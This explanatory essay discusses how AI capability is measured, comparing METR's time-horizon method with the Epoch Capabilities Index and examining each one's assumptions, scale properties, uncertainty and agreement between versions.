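In some domains, human time may not be a good measure of difficulty. When METR tried to apply the method to understanding videos, human time had only a low correlation with AI success, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Another group found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. One can still calculate a horizon in such a domain, but a longer horizon is weak evidence of which tasks a system can do.

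METR's software tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

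Data from AI companies suggest the gap can be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work with horizons that others had extrapolated for the same models from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Extrapolation error may explain some of the difference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of messier work.

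### Why horizons grow exponentially

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that exponential growth in horizons shows exponential growth in capability. It notes that the horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points of raw score, the share of METR's tasks that a system completes. Horizons therefore grow exponentially when scores rise steadily.

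Much of this relation comes from the choice of tasks. They take humans from about one second to more than 20 hours, a range of about 16 doublings, and are spread roughly evenly across it on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of the horizon therefore puts roughly another sixteenth of the tasks, or six percentage points, within reach. This explains why the two measures move together, but not which one better measures capability.

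The essay's main argument is that the time a task takes a person may grow exponentially with its difficulty. A child who has not memorised the multiplication table can still work out an answer fairly quickly, but a problem from a doctoral examination might take someone without the training weeks of study. Psychologists who study completion times commonly use a model in which each added step of difficulty multiplies the time by a constant, and a more able person takes a constant fraction of the time others need. If that model is right, steady growth in AI ability would produce exponential growth in horizons because of how human completion times increase with difficulty.

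Treating capability as directly proportional to time horizon also has strange consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the 426-minute gain between them would be a larger advance than all previous progress in AI combined.

One reply is that the relation between AI success and the logarithm of human time is an empirical finding. The method does not guarantee it, as the video tasks show. METR also compared several growth curves for the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This supports the claim that horizons grow exponentially, which the essay accepts, but it does not show that capability grows exponentially.

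Another reply is that human time matters in itself. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so the ability to do tasks twice as long could be worth about twice as much. The essay calls this reasonable but notes that the link between time horizons and economic value has been loose so far. Horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of programmers' productivity found effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats on the gain.

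The essay is right that the horizon does not measure amounts of capability. Its logarithm is a more plausible candidate, but equal increases in it don't correspond to equal gains in capability either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and compared this with how long it takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

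### How the time horizon answers the five questions

The time horizon measures how long people take to do the tasks that an AI system can do. Human time has a true zero and a standard unit, so it makes sense to say that one system's horizon is twice another's. But being able to do tasks that take people twice as long does not make a system twice as capable.

The reference consists of METR's tasks and its records of human times. About 85% of the tasks are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from repeating a measurement. Outsiders can still check the calculations, because the data and analysis code are public. Nguyen and Fithian have done so, as has ErnestScribbler.

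METR fits each system's curve separately, so new AI systems do not affect the horizons of earlier ones. This is an advantage of basing task difficulty on human working time. The choice of tasks matters far more, and Barry considers it the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, often a factor of two in either direction.

METR's margins of error cover this uncertainty. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and fitting the curve again each time. The margins leave out errors in the human times and in the choice of curve. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the margins by 14%, but this does not cover the possibility that the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow.

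## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale joined from many benchmarks

Timing people on every new task is slow and expensive, whereas benchmark results are plentiful and often free. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses only these results to give each model a single number, even if some of the models have never been tested on the same informative benchmark.

This happens often with models of different ages. Meta's LLaMA-65B, from early 2023, solved 54% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but would get almost nothing right on the far harder FrontierMath. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 27% of FrontierMath, and GSM8K would be too easy for it. Other models link these two tests through a third, a mock mathematics competition. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K but 7% on the mock competition, and o3-mini scored 77% on the mock competition but 11% on FrontierMath. One can use these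 scores to estimate how much harder each test is than the last, and from that how far apart LLaMA-65B and GPT-5 are.

### How the calculation works

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They use the familiar success curve, but with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's steepness and σ is the logistic function. The steepness depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the curve is steep. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallower curve.

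Item response theory normally uses the result of each question. Ho and colleagues use average scores instead because many benchmarks don't come with question-level results. This lets them include more benchmarks, but they acknowledge that splitting a benchmark in half and entering the halves separately would double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so the method estimates all three together. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They started with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusted them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. The calculation ignores release dates and computing power, so it assumes no trend over time.

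Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a steepness of 1. According to the formula, the first model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is 1 unit below it, so they are 3 units apart. If the steepness is 2, the same scores put them only 1.5 units apart. The two models' results on other benchmarks help determine which steepness is right.

Success curves don't determine the scale's zero or its unit, however many benchmarks are included, so the index's makers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The published index instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them.

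GPT-5's value is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the published index. On the paper's scale, it is 46% higher (2.65 versus 1.81). Neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, because both depend on where the makers set each scale's zero.

### Values and findings

The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a value of 126, OpenAI's o1 143 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 162. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The trend Epoch fitted in September had projected about 168 for a leading model at that time, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174.

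The best-known finding from the index is that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, selected the 17 that had the highest index value at release, and compared a single straight line through these points with two joined lines. The best fit had a break on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the date of the break could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch did not test whether growth had instead accelerated smoothly.

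Ho and colleagues found a similar speed-up of 1.95 times, also in April 2024. But when they ran their procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch compared two types of model instead of searching for a date. The best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for the best non-reasoning models.

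Ho and colleagues also used the index to estimate algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model of a given ability. They first looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differed in size but shared a training recipe, and each doubling of computing power added about 0.12 units of ability on the paper's scale. Leading models were improving by about 0.30 units a year more than their computing power explained. Gaining that much from computing power alone would take about two and a half doublings, or about six times as much.

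This estimate does not depend on the choice of unit, but it does depend on the length of the intervals, because the Llama models are mostly lower on the scale than the leading models. The result also varies between families, from 4 times a year with Llama 2 to 20 times a year with Llama 3.1, or from 1 to 50 times with the statistical margins included.

A third use is to predict METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had tested, and kept the rest to check it. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of ability, or about 4.5 points on the index.

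The index does not use human working times, so this agreement gives some support to both scales. The agreement is less impressive because both quantities were rising throughout the same years, and almost any two measures of AI progress would correlate strongly over that period.

### Whether every point is the same size

One needs an interval scale to say that progress sped up. Epoch AI claims that its index is such a scale, and says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not increase in proportion to the index.

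The equal steps come from the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose for its simplicity. They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone do not show which is right. The choice of curve can change the measured size of an improvement. On the logistic curve, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes twice as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 60%, while on the straight line the two gains are equal. The difference is probably smaller for the index as a whole, because a model near the top of one benchmark is often in the middle of another, where the curves are similar.

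A stricter model could give the intervals a firmer basis. In a Rasch model, every item has the same steepness, so the ratio between two test-takers' odds of success is the same on every item. Researchers can check whether this holds. The benchmarks in the index differ in steepness. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles).

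| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score of a model at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten-point increase in the index multiplies the odds of success by about 2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. Epoch could keep only benchmarks of similar steepness, but the index would then cover fewer kinds of task. Even on a perfect Rasch scale, equal intervals would be equal only in how much they multiply the odds of correctly answering questions like those on the test. They might not be equal amounts of capability, a problem Michell raised about mental tests.

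The changing set of benchmarks may also be a problem. As old benchmarks become saturated, the best models have to be compared on new ones. If the new ones are steeper, scores on them rise quickly even when ability grows at a steady rate. The method is meant to correct for this by estimating each benchmark's steepness, but it can do so only where models also have informative scores on other benchmarks. Epoch's current method also assumes that steepness values cluster around a common average. This could lead it to underestimate the steepness of a very steep benchmark and count some of that steepness as growth in ability.

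The evidence for an acceleration rests mainly on benchmarks that span the April 2024 frontier, separating models both above and below it. If all distances above that level were shrunk by a factor of 1.85, the acceleration would vanish, and benchmarks entirely above it would fit as well as before, with steeper curves. Only the benchmarks that span it could show that the change was a mistake, so a test using them alone would be more convincing than the existing ones.

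Ho and colleagues checked how much the choice of benchmarks matters. They dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, and growth stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases, close to the original 0.55. Changing the benchmark that fixes the scale also made little difference. They then compared the benchmarks on which AI companies report their own results with the rest, in case companies were training their models to do well on the ones they report. Abilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks companies report, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

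These checks support the average rate of growth more than the acceleration, because dropping benchmarks at random does not reveal a bias that all the newer ones share. METR's horizons are better evidence of acceleration, since they do not depend on the steepness of benchmarks. Epoch found a speed-up there too, though a smaller one (40%) that came in October 2024. Progress probably did accelerate in 2024, but the index alone is not enough to establish by how much.

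### One dimension or several

A single number can describe a model's ability only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything else. This is largely true of the benchmarks in the index. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average.

The exceptions differ by developer. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models show the reverse. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who found that two dimensions account for most of the differences in benchmark scores. The first is close to the index, and he called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

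Epoch now publishes separate values for some domains. A model with a mathematics value of 170 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with an overall value of 170 would be expected to do. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives these figures for two leading models.

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
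| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra is ahead overall, but someone choosing a model to write software would do better to look at the second column. The overall order of two such close models also depends on the mix of benchmarks, so Claude Fable 5.1 could move ahead if Epoch added enough software benchmarks.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic calculates its own index by the same method. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic introduced this index in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and builds it from both internal and external benchmarks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), compares trends in such an index with trends in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training.

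oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, refers to the index as "AECI" and lists some of its values. They can be compared with Epoch's values from September 2026.

| Model | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | about 129 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 | 141.8 |
| o1 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
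| o3 | 149 | 147.1 |

The two indexes agree to within about 2 points, which is encouraging for the method. But the distance from GPT-4o to o3 is 22 points on Anthropic's index and about 18 on Epoch's, so the points are not quite the same size. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and outsiders cannot check whether the indexes still agree for newer models because they cannot run Anthropic's internal benchmarks. It is safer not to compare values from the two indexes directly.

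This could matter for policy. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure what models learn in later training. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but differ by 10 points on Anthropic's index. A capability index would reflect such gains, but a limit of 180 points would bind two companies equally only if both calculated the index from the same benchmarks.

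### The five questions

The index measures performance on benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it probably gives too much weight to mathematics and reasoning. High values do not guarantee success at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

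Two reference models set the index's zero and unit, so it is at best an interval scale. In an early version, the model set at 150 was GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort. A later version used GPT-5 with high effort, which had scored 149.6 in the early version. Epoch has said it may revisit the two reference values.

Epoch maintains the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The reference models belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, though, and Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3.5 Sonnet through its own developer API in October 2025. The model's existing scores remain, but testing it on new benchmarks is now harder, so comparisons between it and the newest models will become less direct.

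A model's value can change even if the model does not, because each update recalculates every ability and difficulty. ADeLe's demand levels and METR's task lengths stay the same when new models appear. The table shows three versions of the index, the second of which also included some older models with fewer scores.

| Model | Early version | Data to December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
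| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 134.9 | 140.4 | 140.6 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 147.4 | 146.9 |

Most of these changes are small, but the score of the Chinese model Kimi K2 rose by almost 6 points, equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate. Any quoted value should therefore include its date.

Epoch publishes a 90% interval for each value. In September 2026 the interval was 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5 and 86 to 103 for LLaMA-7B. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian method, which calculates a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and steepness. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The two reference models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, so every other model's interval is relative to them.

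The intervals assume that the logistic curve and the single dimension are correct, and the results also depend on some technical choices. A model reaches 100% on the curve only if its ability is infinite, so Epoch treats a perfect score as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI, a predicted score of 99.9% corresponds to an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% to one 44 points above it. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the choice of cutoff affects the index. This problem is likely to grow as the best models get perfect scores on more benchmarks.
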